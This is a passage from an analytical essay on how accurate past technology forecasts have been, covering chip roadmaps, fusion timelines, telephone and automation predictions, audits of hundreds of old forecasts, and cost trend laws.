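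Companies treated the roadmap's dates partly as a minimum standard to beat. When the industry moved faster than the schedule, new editions changed it, and the 1997 edition moved the 180 nm generation from 2001 to 1999. A fair test has to use the original dates, because an organisation that keeps revising its forecasts will always have a recent one that looks accurate.

The industry had much less success with clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor can take each second. The 2001 edition of the roadmap projected about 6.7 gigahertz (GHz, or billion cycles per second) for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 29 GHz for 2016. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor in 2004, and its fastest desktop chips still ran at only about 4 GHz in 2016, about a seventh of the projected speed.

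The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In each generation engineers had reduced a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their previous size. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same proportion, and clock speed rose by a factor of about 1.4. Power per transistor therefore changed by 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or roughly half. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre stayed about the same.

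In the early 2000s engineers could no longer reduce the voltage at the old rate, because the transistors leaked too much current when switched off. With constant voltage, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1.4, so each transistor uses about as much power as before. Doubling the number of transistors per square millimetre then doubles the heat. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, but used the extra ones to put several processors on a chip instead of raising the clock speed further.

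Companies had the same commercial reasons to pursue smaller transistors and faster chips, and many of the same experts worked on both targets. Coordination helped to deliver smaller transistors because engineers could still solve the manufacturing problems, but agreeing on dates could not remove the heat from faster chips at a reasonable cost.

### Fusion power and the slipping dates

Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, shows what can happen when planners control neither the budget nor the technical difficulties. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five levels of funding. At the highest level, a demonstration power plant would operate in 1990. The next three levels gave dates of 1993, 1998 and 2005, and the lowest was not expected to lead to a demonstration plant at all.

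In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but it did not then provide the necessary money. By the late 1980s spending was below even the lowest level in the plan. No country had built a demonstration plant by 2005, or in the two decades after.

Supporters of fusion can fairly object to calling 1990 a failed forecast, because the date depended on funding that never arrived. The plan's forecast for the lowest level of spending was correct, but this is weak evidence of foresight, since the outcome would have been the same if fusion were much harder than the planners thought. Only a well-funded programme could have tested whether their dates were realistic.

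ITER, an experimental reactor in France, is closer to such a test, because the European Union and six other partners, including the United States and China, agreed to pay for it. They signed the agreement in 2006 and expected the reactor to produce its first plasma, the hot electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. Later schedules moved this to 2019 and then 2025. In 2024 the ITER organisation proposed starting research in 2034 and using the fuel needed for substantial fusion power in 2039. Political arrangements, manufacturing faults and the pandemic caused some of the delay, so it does not measure the difficulty of the physics alone. But it shows that even a large budget and a formal international commitment are not enough to make a roadmap's dates reliable.

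Chip makers could sell each new generation of chips and use the income to develop the next. They also learned quickly from customers whether the product worked. A fusion programme has no electricity to sell until it has solved most of its problems, so it depends on governments to keep funding it through every delay.

### When accuracy shows foresight

A forecast's accuracy is better evidence of foresight when the forecaster could not affect the result. Peters had no power to order the weapons in his novel, although he may have learned what the Army was developing through his work as an intelligence officer. The semiconductor roadmap influenced the spending of a whole industry, so its success with smaller transistors reflects both technical judgement and coordination. Separating the two would require knowing how fast the industry would have advanced without the roadmap. Chips had been improving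 rapidly for decades before 1992, so the roadmap cannot deserve all the credit for later progress.

Failures can be easier to interpret than successes. If an organisation has the money, wants the result and still misses its date, it has probably misjudged the technology or its own ability to manage the work. The clock-speed forecasts are a clear example. If funding disappears, as it did for American fusion research, the forecasters may instead have misjudged the politics. A useful roadmap would therefore forecast the budget separately from what researchers will achieve at each level of spending, as the 1976 fusion plan did in part.

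A computer company in 1995 could plan around the next generation of chips whether the dates came from insight or from the industry's determination to meet them. The distinction matters much more when planners want to apply the same confidence to another technology. The record of chip miniaturisation is a reason to trust dates when many companies are working towards the same target, each step pays for the next and engineers can see how to continue. It is little reason to trust a date for an invention that still needs a scientific breakthrough.

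## Forecasts of social and economic effects

The semiconductor roadmap included dates for smaller transistors, but no forecasts of how cheap computing would affect offices, newspapers or elections. People outside an industry usually care more about these effects than about the devices, and writers have predicted them for as long as they have predicted inventions.

### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

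*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions about new technologies and their effects with what had happened since. The sample contained 1,556 published predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980).

Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true. Counting those still "on the way" is generous, as is counting "partly realised" forecasts in Japan's surveys, so a strict hit rate would be lower. Albright's judges later rated as correct about 45 of the 100 innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted in 1967. These two results show no improvement in forecasting between the early twentieth century and the 1960s, but the comparison is rough because the predictions and scoring rules differed.

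Wise also found that predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves. In a sample this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If half of the predictions had been about effects, a gap of about five percentage points would have been enough. The finding is therefore good evidence that effects were harder to predict, but not that they were much harder.

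People who predicted no change did about as well as people who predicted change. Expertise also made little difference. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject, though Armstrong, describing the same study, says that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do a little better. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, cite a later experiment in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate a technology's success.

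Armstrong concluded that anyone who needs a forecast of change should hire the cheapest expert. Most of his evidence comes from finance and psychology, where people predicted share prices or patients' behaviour, so it supports this advice less well for technology. But the evidence suggests that newspapers were wrong to treat eminence as a qualification for forecasting. Before the Chicago exposition of 1893, a press syndicate asked 74 writers, officials, business leaders, clergymen and other notables what American life would be like in the 1990s, according to American Heritage.

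The English novelist H. G. Wells appears to have done much better than the Americans in Wise's study. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises a review by Paul Crabtree, who judged about 80% of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right. Wells foresaw limited-access motorways and the merging of the cities between Boston and Washington. However, the figure is one reader's judgement of a famous author, and it includes predictions that were only partly right.

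### What people expected of the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compares the social effects people expected from the telephone with what happened.

Elon University lists some of the predictions about the telephone that Pool recorded. People said that it would strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, change marketing, politics and war, take business from the postal service, and let people leave the cities and work more flexibly. Many of these predictions came true in some sense, but they didn't specify how large the effects had to be, and the telephone was seldom the only cause. Americans left the cities in large numbers after 1945, for example, but cars, new roads and cheap mortgages probably mattered more.

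The telephone also helped to concentrate people. In 1908 John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued that skyscrapers would be impractical without it, because messengers would fill the lifts. Forecasters could have claimed success whether they had predicted denser cities or more scattered ones.

Journalists and reformers, not telephone engineers or the police, wrongly predicted that telephones would defeat crime. Historians and social scientists, who had the most reason to study the subject, made very few significant forecasts.

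Others misjudged how people would use the telephone. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* reports that many people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to carry concerts, plays and news to audiences at home. In 1893 the entrepreneur Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers, but radio later met the same demand better.

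According to Book and Frontani, Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, but that few forecasts contained any market analysis. Alexander Graham Bell considered both. In 1878 he described a network in which wires from homes, shops and factories would meet at a central office, and central offices in different cities would be connected. William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union, had turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876. Orton knew the communications business as well as anyone, but he judged the telephone by the needs of a company that sent telegrams.

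This explanation fits Wise's result, since forecasters could not tell from technical knowledge alone what customers would pay for, but it is less well tested. Pool identified the good forecasters after seeing the outcome, and Bell was helping to build the network he described, so his forecast was partly a plan. Pool was modest about what such studies could establish, writing that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

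In *Megamistakes* (1989), Steven Schnaars reached a similar conclusion about more recent business forecasts. Only about 20% of them proved accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. Schnaars argued that forecasters were so impressed by new technology that they failed to ask whether it offered customers enough for the price.

Book and Frontani applied Pool's approach to 244 predictions about the Internet that newspapers, magazines and one influential book published between 1993 and 1995. By then the Internet's effects were easier to imagine than when the Army's experts overlooked them in the 1992 study. Many of the predictions described how easy access to information would change democracy, commerce and international relations. Book and Frontani sorted the predictions by theme, which does not produce a hit rate. Some of the themes, such as the Internet changing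 the world, are too vague to be proved wrong.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

By the 1970s the US government was paying specialists to forecast the effects of technology. The National Bureau of Standards quoted a definition from the time that described technology assessment as identifying the "actual or potential secondary effects" of a technology on society, politics, the economy or the environment. The National Science Foundation funded 43 such assessments between 1971 and 1977, according to Coates.

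Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after a proposal for a board that would give it "early warning" of technology's consequences. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the OTA, which began work in January 1974. Kunkle records in *Office of Technology Assessment* that the office had produced about 750 reports by the time it closed in September 1995.

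No one seems to have calculated a hit rate for these reports as a whole, and many would be hard to score. *Critical Connections*, the Office of Technology Assessment's study of new communication technologies, states that who benefits and who bears the costs "will depend on decisions now being made" by governments and companies. Congress needed this kind of analysis because it was making some of those decisions. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if it specifies the decisions and what would follow from each, as the 1976 fusion plan did for different levels of funding.

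OTA sometimes made firmer forecasts. In a 1982 report on electronic mail, its analysts expected the volume of conventional mail to peak within about ten years. American mail volume instead grew from 114 billion items in 1982 to 213 billion in 2006, then began a long decline. The analysts were right that electronic messages would replace letters, but computers also made it cheaper to send bills, bank statements and targeted advertisements by post. The peak came about 14 years later than they expected, far outside a 30% tolerance window.

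The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists other objections from critics in Congress: that the reports were slow, expensive and sometimes biased, that the office duplicated other agencies' work, and that it was inconsistent in identifying social and ethical implications. The last complaint comes closest to a judgement of OTA's foresight, but it is not a measure of accuracy. The closure is therefore little evidence of how well OTA's analysts predicted effects.

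### Jobs lost to automation

Forecasts about jobs are easier to test than many other forecasts of effects, because governments count jobs. In the 1964 RAND study, the median date for office automation displacing 25% of the work force was 1975. By then about 86 million Americans had jobs, up from 69 million in 1964, and the number of clerical workers had grown. The forecast failed if "displace" meant that a quarter of workers would be left without work, but employment figures cannot show whether it was right if the word meant only that they would move to different tasks.

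In March 1964 a group of activists, economists and scientists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines would produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour. Wages could then no longer distribute income, they said, so the government should guarantee everyone an income.

US unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the fall, so those five years are an imperfect test of the memorandum's forecast, but employment kept growing and reached 137 million in 2000. The memorandum gave no deadline, so its defenders can argue that the forecast was early rather than wrong.

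A national commission on automation, which Congress set up the same year, made a better forecast. Its members concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and they blamed persistent unemployment mainly on weak demand. They also expected rapid technical progress, but they disagreed with the memorandum about how the economy would respond to it.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, is the best-known modern estimate of how many jobs could be automated. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, assuming plentiful data and the best equipment of the time. They trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine measures of what each job requires, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability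 of being automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

Journalists often reported Frey and Osborne's estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within 20 years. Frey and Osborne had written that these jobs were potentially automatable, perhaps within a decade or two, and that their study did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. They warned that cheap labour, regulation and political resistance could slow the process. Journalists confused technical feasibility with actual effects, though Frey and Osborne made that mistake easier by suggesting a timeframe.

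Their figure also depended on treating each occupation as a unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) study, examined the tasks that individual workers reported. Many bookkeepers, for example, also deal with clients or solve problems in groups. They estimated that only 9% of American jobs were highly automatable. The gap between 47% and 9% shows how much the estimate depends on the method, but neither figure is a forecast of employment.

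Several researchers have nevertheless compared the estimates with what happened to jobs. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), also at the OECD, examined 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Total employment grew in all of them. Employment rose by 6% in the occupations most at risk of automation and by 18% in those least at risk, so the risk estimates gave some indication of which jobs would grow more slowly.

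Coelli and Borland (2019) used a more demanding test, asking whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities helped to predict changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. They found that the probabilities added no predictive power beyond older measures of how routine each job was. Those measures are a good baseline because economists already knew that routine work was declining, and the results of Frey and Osborne's elaborate model appear to reflect the same trend.

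The results for individual occupations were similarly mixed. The model had rated telemarketers 99% likely to be automatable and bank tellers 98%, and American employers cut the number of both between 2013 and 2019. But over the same period they employed more cashiers (rated 97%), accountants (94%) and drivers of heavy lorries (79%).

This evidence refutes the popular version of Frey and Osborne's claim for the years before 2020, when the United States was adding jobs and unemployment fell to about 3.5%. It does not refute their actual claim, because their two-decade period runs until 2033 and employers may still prefer to hire people for jobs that could be automated. Employment before 2020 is also weak evidence about the effects of later AI systems, which can do some of the creative work that the model treated as difficult to automate.

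### Why effects are harder to predict than arrival

The number of people in an occupation can be written as

L = Q × a,

where Q is the quantity of work that customers buy and a is the labour needed for each unit. An engineer may be able to predict that a machine will reduce a by 40%. Employment falls by 40% only if Q stays the same. If lower prices or better service increase Q by 67%, employment does not change at all, because 1.67 × 0.6 is about 1.

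Cash machines had roughly this effect on American bank tellers. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch employed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. The total number of urban tellers therefore fell by only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93).

Cheaper branches were only part of the reason. Congress had also relaxed the rules on opening branches across state lines, and banks had given tellers more selling to do. The number of tellers fell much faster in the 2010s, when customers moved to online and mobile banking. To predict the number of tellers in 2004 and 2019, someone in 1970 would have needed to foresee not only that cash machines would work, but also the change in the law, the banks' strategy and the smartphone.

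Each extra condition lowers the probability of a particular outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology has an 80% chance of working. If it works, it has a 70% chance of becoming cheap enough, then a 70% chance of being allowed by law, and then a 70% chance of not being replaced by a rival. Every step is likely, but the probability of all four is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 27%. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's related point that if three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, an analyst should predict the third and also expect to be wrong.

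An effect can also come about in a way the forecasters did not foresee, so it is more likely than any single chain of events implies. In 1982 researchers at the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, forecast that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Videotex, a system for calling up pages of text on a home screen, failed commercially in the United States. But about 42% of American households had Internet access in 2000, and they used it for shopping, banking and messages, much as the researchers had expected them to use videotex. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* credits the study with considerable foresight. A strict scorer would call the forecast a failure because it named the wrong technology, but it would still have been useful to a shopkeeper or a newspaper owner.

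People also respond to forecasts. A government that expects mass unemployment may retrain workers or change taxes, and so prevent it. *What we got wrong*, the European Union Institute for Security Studies' review of its own errors, lists policy changes among the reasons expected events fail to happen.

When people act to prevent a predicted problem, it may be unclear even afterwards whether the forecast was right. In the late 1990s experts warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong. The repairs prevented some failures, but countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so the warnings were probably exaggerated.

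## Audits of hundreds of old forecasts, 2012 to 2019

Almost every score so far comes from reviewers who set their own rules, so nobody can directly compare, for example, Kahn and Wiener's hit rate with that of the Army's scientists. The Tauri Group, an American consulting firm whose team later became part of Bryce Space and Technology, tried to solve this problem by collecting forecasts from many documents and scoring them all in the same way.

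### The Pentagon's audit

The US Defense Department wanted to know how accurate existing forecasting methods were so that it could judge new methods against them. The Tauri Group checked about 300 technology forecasts in 2011 and expanded the work in 2012. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an account of the 2012 report on the trade site New Space Economy, reports that the researchers extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to verify 1,055.

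They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, its horizon and the maturity of the technology. The tolerance window was 30% of the horizon, as in the 2018 audit.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published results from the project in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Kott and Perconti, who cite the paper, give its success rates as 38% to 39% for horizons up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. The longer forecasts succeeded less often even though the window gave them more room for error.

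The 14% success rate for forecasts looking more than ten years ahead may rest on few forecasts. Mullins, who worked on all of these audits, links the 2013 paper to the 2011 project, which had about 300 forecasts, rather than to the sample of 1,055. If 60 of those 300 looked more than ten years ahead, 14% would mean about eight successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 24%. Even 24% is well below 38%, and short-range forecasts also did better in the larger 2012 sample, so success rates probably do fall as forecasts look further ahead. This result doesn't cover horizons beyond 20 years, because Fye and colleagues removed those forecasts as outliers.

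### From 769 forecasts to 435

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether these findings held for forecasts at least ten years ahead, including forecasts about subjects other than technology. He chose 17 documents for a new audit, looking for authors who had put in substantial effort, wrote for demanding readers and seemed aware of how hard forecasting is. Because he selected for careful forecasting, his results don't represent typical forecasts.

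Mullins and her team excluded one document because it only repeated other people's forecasts. From the other 16, they extracted 769 forecasts and rejected eight as too vague or as claims about causes, which left 761. They determined the outcomes of 435 of these and lacked the time or evidence to settle the rest. Of the 435, 152 (35%) succeeded.

For the statistical tests, Mullins removed another 12 forecasts with timing errors of more than 23 years. All 12 were failures, so removing them raised the success rate to 36%. In five of the 12 cases, the event had supposedly happened before anyone forecast it, which suggests that the researchers had misread those forecasts.

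The unverified forecasts could change the success rate much more. If all 326 had failed, the rate for the 761 would be 20%, and if all 326 had succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 435 verified forecasts may not be representative, because a forecast that can be checked against an official statistic is easier to verify than one about the use of a new device.

The table shows the eight documents with the most verified forecasts, plus the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

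| Document | Method | Verified | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | Quantitative trends | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| UN, urban and rural population (1969) | Quantitative trends | 40 | 17 | 43% |
| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* | Qualitative trends | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| UN, world economy to 2000 (1990) | Models | 38 | 15 | 39% |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* | Scenarios | 32 | 12 | 38% |
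| US government, *Global 2000* (1980) | Models | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| IPCC, first assessment (1990) | Mostly published research and scenarios | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| OECD, *Facing the Future* (1979) | Scenarios | 76 | 19 | 25% |
| RAND study (1964) | Expert opinion | 61 | 11 | 18% |

Mullins's own table prints 6.7% for the IPCC and 16.4% for RAND, but neither figure matches the number of successes beside it.

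By subject, the success rate was 41% for population, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, 31% for energy, 29% for the environment and 18% for the economy. Only the economy's rate clearly differed from the rest, perhaps partly because of how the forecasts were scored. One forecast was that the world economy would grow by an average of 3.5% a year from 1990 to 2000. The researchers tested it against growth in 2000 alone, so an unusual year could have changed the result.

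### Whether accuracy falls with the horizon

In the 2018 audit, the success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead, and 36% for longer ones. Mullins concluded that forecasts were no more accurate for one time frame than for another. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that accuracy falls sharply after ten years.

Part of the explanation is that the window widens with the horizon. The table compares the success rates with Mullins's estimates for random guessing.

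| Horizon | Window on either side | Success by guessing | Success of forecasts in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 years | 12% | 34% |
| 20 years | 6 years | 22% | 33% (11–20 years) |
| 30 years | 9 years | 32% | 36% (over 20 years) |

Under this rule, the success rate can stay the same while forecasts become much less accurate. If forecasters typically miss by a quarter of the horizon, a ten-year forecast will be off by 2.5 years and a thirty-year forecast by 7.5 years, but both will count as successes. The thirty-year forecast is still worse for someone deciding when to build a factory. The advantage over guessing also shrinks, from 22 percentage points at ten years to about four at thirty.

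Both audits used the same widening window, so it can't explain all of the difference between their success rates. At 11 to 20 years, the only range both covered, the success rate was 14% in the earlier audit and 33% in the later one. The mix of documents probably accounts for much of this gap, because the earlier audit covered only technology, while the later one included slow-changing subjects such as population.

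Much of the success of the technology forecasts in the 2018 audit came from two NASA documents, in which 34 of 65 forecasts succeeded. If all 65 counted as technology forecasts, only 13 of the remaining 63 technology forecasts succeeded, or 21%, which is much closer to the earlier 14%.

The 2018 audit also included no forecasts of less than ten years, so it cannot show whether accuracy falls between short and long horizons. It had only 47 ten-year forecasts, and their true success rate could plausibly be from 22% to 48%. The earlier finding still stands, and the later audit shows only that the success rate did not keep falling after ten years under a rule that became more lenient.

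### Whether trend analysis beats expert opinion

Mullins also concluded that forecasts based on trends are more accurate than those based on expert opinion. The table leaves out two small groups. All seven forecasts about farming that combined several methods were correct, and one of the eight forecasts that drew on published sources was correct.

| Method | Documents | Forecasts | Happened at any time before the audit | Happened within the window |
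|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 3 | 80 | 68% | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 1 | 37 | 70% | 41% |
| Models | 5 | 109 | 59% | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 4 | 133 | 52% | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 2 | 61 | 36% | 16% |

The result for expert opinion rests almost entirely on the 1964 RAND study, which supplied 60 of the 61 forecasts. The other came from a US intelligence report. RAND's panels chose unusually ambitious subjects, such as controlling the weather, and often looked 36 years ahead. Their low score could reflect the use of expert opinion, the difficulty of the subjects, the vague wording or the optimism of the 1960s. No statistical test can separate these explanations, because nearly all the forecasts share all four features.

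The success rate of quantitative trend forecasts also depends heavily on one document. Without the forecasts from NASA's *Outlook for Space*, the rate falls from 48% to 37%, about the same as for models. The audit's source list shows that these forecasts came from a 1975 technical volume on managing information. Forecasts about computing and communications also did best in Albright's review, so the subject may have helped as much as the method.

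Both NASA volumes are labelled trend analysis, although expert judgement shaped every forecast in them. According to the same source list, each forecast in the *Outlook for Space* volume was written by a single person working on that technology. For the other volume, NASA relied on experts to extend the trends and sought their consensus. The audit is therefore evidence that NASA's specialists did better on space technology than RAND's panels did on a much wider range of subjects.

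Fye and colleagues found that expert methods produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods produced the most accurate dates. They inferred that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This is plausible, since a specialist may know that an idea is sound without knowing who will pay for it.

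The 2018 figures suggest the opposite. Only 36% of the events the experts forecast had happened at all, the lowest share of any method in the table. Almost all of those experts were from RAND, so the result doesn't refute the earlier conclusion, but it shows how much the answer depends on the documents chosen.

Mullins's finding that forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late is also limited, because it covers only the 248 forecasts whose events the researchers could date. It leaves out the other 187, many of which predicted events that still hadn't happened. Counting only the events that happened makes the RAND panels look too cautious. Those events came about six years earlier than predicted on average, but nearly two-thirds of the events the panels predicted had not happened by the time of the audit.

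### The comparison with random guessing

Mullins concluded that every method was more accurate than an uninformed guess, but her results do not show this for expert opinion. She estimated that guessing would score 21%, and expert opinion scored only 17% after she removed the outliers. Her statistical test checked whether a method's score was too far below 21% to be explained by bad luck. Expert opinion did not score that low, and she misread this as evidence that it was better than guessing. Trend, model and scenario forecasts scored clearly above 21%, so her conclusion holds for them if that estimate is sound.

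However, the 21% baseline is an average over horizons from 1 to 36 years, and every forecast in the audit looked at least ten years ahead. If the horizons were spread evenly within each of her three groups, the baseline for this sample should be about 25%. The overall success rate of 35% would still be higher, but by ten percentage points instead of 14.

The calculation also assumes a single year for each forecast, but some forecasts gave a range. NASA predicted that between 1975 and 2000 its space programme would collect more data than it had in 1974. The researchers counted this as a success with a timing error of half a year, because they dated the event to 1988 and the middle of the range was 1987.5. Almost any growth in the space programme would have made the forecast true, so the small error is not evidence that NASA was good at predicting timing.

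Finally, the tests treat the forecasts as independent when many are not. The same NASA volume contains two forecasts that a satellite would send back ten trillion bits of images a day by 2000. No satellite did, so one mistake counted as two failures. The UN's 40 population forecasts presumably shared assumptions about birth rates and migration, so a single error could have made many of them wrong. The audit's 435 forecasts therefore provide less evidence than 435 independent ones would, and its results are less certain than the statistical tests imply.

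### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser was disappointed with the audit he had commissioned, mainly because Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, although many predicted what the world would be like in a given year.

For example, NASA predicted in 1975 that its deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would each have two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna in 1985. The researchers marked this as wrong by 13 years because it was already true in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the researchers counted the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the window.

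The rule could also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. Mullins states that the sample contained no predictions that something would not happen, but Muehlhauser found one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Many forecasts of this general kind received a timing error of zero. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should draw "major substantive conclusions" from the audit, though the collection could be useful to anyone willing to score it differently. The team had registered its plan in advance, and it published its verdicts and evidence, so others can rescore the forecasts.

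Muehlhauser blamed most of the difficulty on the old forecasts themselves, and listed seven obstacles to learning from them.

| Obstacle | Could a better audit remove it? |
|---|---|
| Vague wording | Partly, by scoring each plausible reading |
| Missing or unreliable evidence | Partly, with more time and better archives |
| No stated probabilities | No |
| No baseline | Partly, by extending the trends known at the time |
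| Weak incentives to be accurate | No |
| No way to identify what made forecasts accurate | Only slightly |
| Doubtful relevance to today's forecasts | No |

More research can sometimes recover missing evidence. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers found figures for other years but not for 2000, so they had to estimate the number. A specialist in urban population might have settled the question, although the forecast also lacked a definition of city boundaries.

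Missing probabilities are much harder to recover. Muehlhauser gives the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. American military chiefs told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy could misunderstand the phrase even from his own advisers, so an auditor reading a similar one 50 years later can't reliably turn it into a number.

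A better audit could compare forecasts of measurable quantities with the trend baseline that Muehlhauser suggests, instead of with the random guesser. That baseline would not work for inventions with no earlier figures, such as the first gene therapy.

These audits came too late to give the original forecasters a stronger reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that many old studies had no definite plan for checking their results, and that even the best-known ones seemed never to have been checked by their own organisers or funders. Japan's surveys are an exception.

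Ideally, a test of which methods make forecasts more accurate would assign methods to forecasters at random. Auditors of old forecasts can't do this, but they can compare forecasts of the same thing. RAND's forecast of world population in 2000 was a billion too low, while the *Global 2000* report's forecast of 6.35 billion was only about a quarter of a billion too high. But RAND's experts were looking 36 years ahead and *Global 2000*'s government modellers only 20, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of method.

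The last obstacle is that the results may not apply to the people who want to use them. Muehlhauser's colleagues at Open Philanthropy made forecasts about the grants they were considering. Many of them had trained in judging probabilities, which the old forecasters had not, but they also wrote their forecasts quickly and often imprecisely. He could not tell whether to expect their forecasts to be more or less accurate than the old ones. The only remedy he saw was for them to record long-range forecasts with probabilities and wait for the outcomes.

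### TechCast's score for itself

TechCast, a long-running project that asks experts about emerging technologies, has reported far better results. Kott and Perconti summarise a 2013 paper by William Halal on the project's annual checks of its own forecasts. For forecasts made ten years ahead, the average error ranged from one year in one direction to three years in the other. Errors of that size would all fall within the 30% window, whereas only about a third of the ten-year forecasts in the 2018 audit did.

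The project's questions are better than most in the old documents because each forecast gives the year when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, a clear threshold for widespread use. But the project apparently checked its forecasts against experts' opinions of whether a technology had reached 30%, not against measured adoption. An expert who is unsure whether the true figure is 20% or 40% could easily get the arrival date wrong by several years, and may be inclined to choose a date closer to the forecast.

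The average should also be reported with a count of the technologies that had not arrived. Because TechCast updates its forecasts continually, a fair test must use the dates it published ten years earlier. An outside auditor with those original dates and independent adoption figures could check whether the project is as accurate as it reports. Without such an audit, its score is weak evidence that technology forecasting has improved.

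## Forecasting technology costs from past trends

People who checked old forecasts often had to guess what the forecaster had meant. Cost forecasts avoid much of this problem because researchers can compare a predicted price with a recorded one. They can also apply one forecasting rule to past data on dozens of technologies and measure its errors. Albright thought Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts succeeded because they followed trends already visible in 1967, and cost records let researchers test how reliable such trends are.

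### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers who study costs use the name for a more general rule, that the cost of a technology falls at a steady rate over time:

C = C₀ × e^(−rt),

where C₀ is the cost today, r is the yearly rate of decline and t is the number of years ahead. If r is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and reaches 37% of its starting level after ten years.

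Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. It relates cost to cumulative production, meaning everything manufacturers have made so far:

C = B × x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants for each technology. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% when production goes from 1,000 units to 2,000, and by another 20% when it reaches 4,000.

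The two laws have different implications for policy. A government can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it if Wright's law describes a real cause, but not if only time matters. Past data rarely show which is true, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite research on production in the Second World War, when military demand drove output. That research suggests that extra demand does lower costs, but a simple time trend predicted costs about equally well.

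The laws also give the same forecasts whenever cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, because w then equals r/g. The forecasts differ only when that growth rate changes. For example, if cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year and cumulative production grows at 0.30, production doubles every 2.3 years, and cost falls by 21% in that time under either law.

### Testing the laws on past data

Researchers test these laws by hindcasting. They choose a past year, fit each law using only earlier data, forecast the later costs and measure the error. For example, they might fit a law to costs from 1970 to 1980 and use it to forecast the cost in each year from 1981 to 1990. They then move the chosen year forward and repeat the test.

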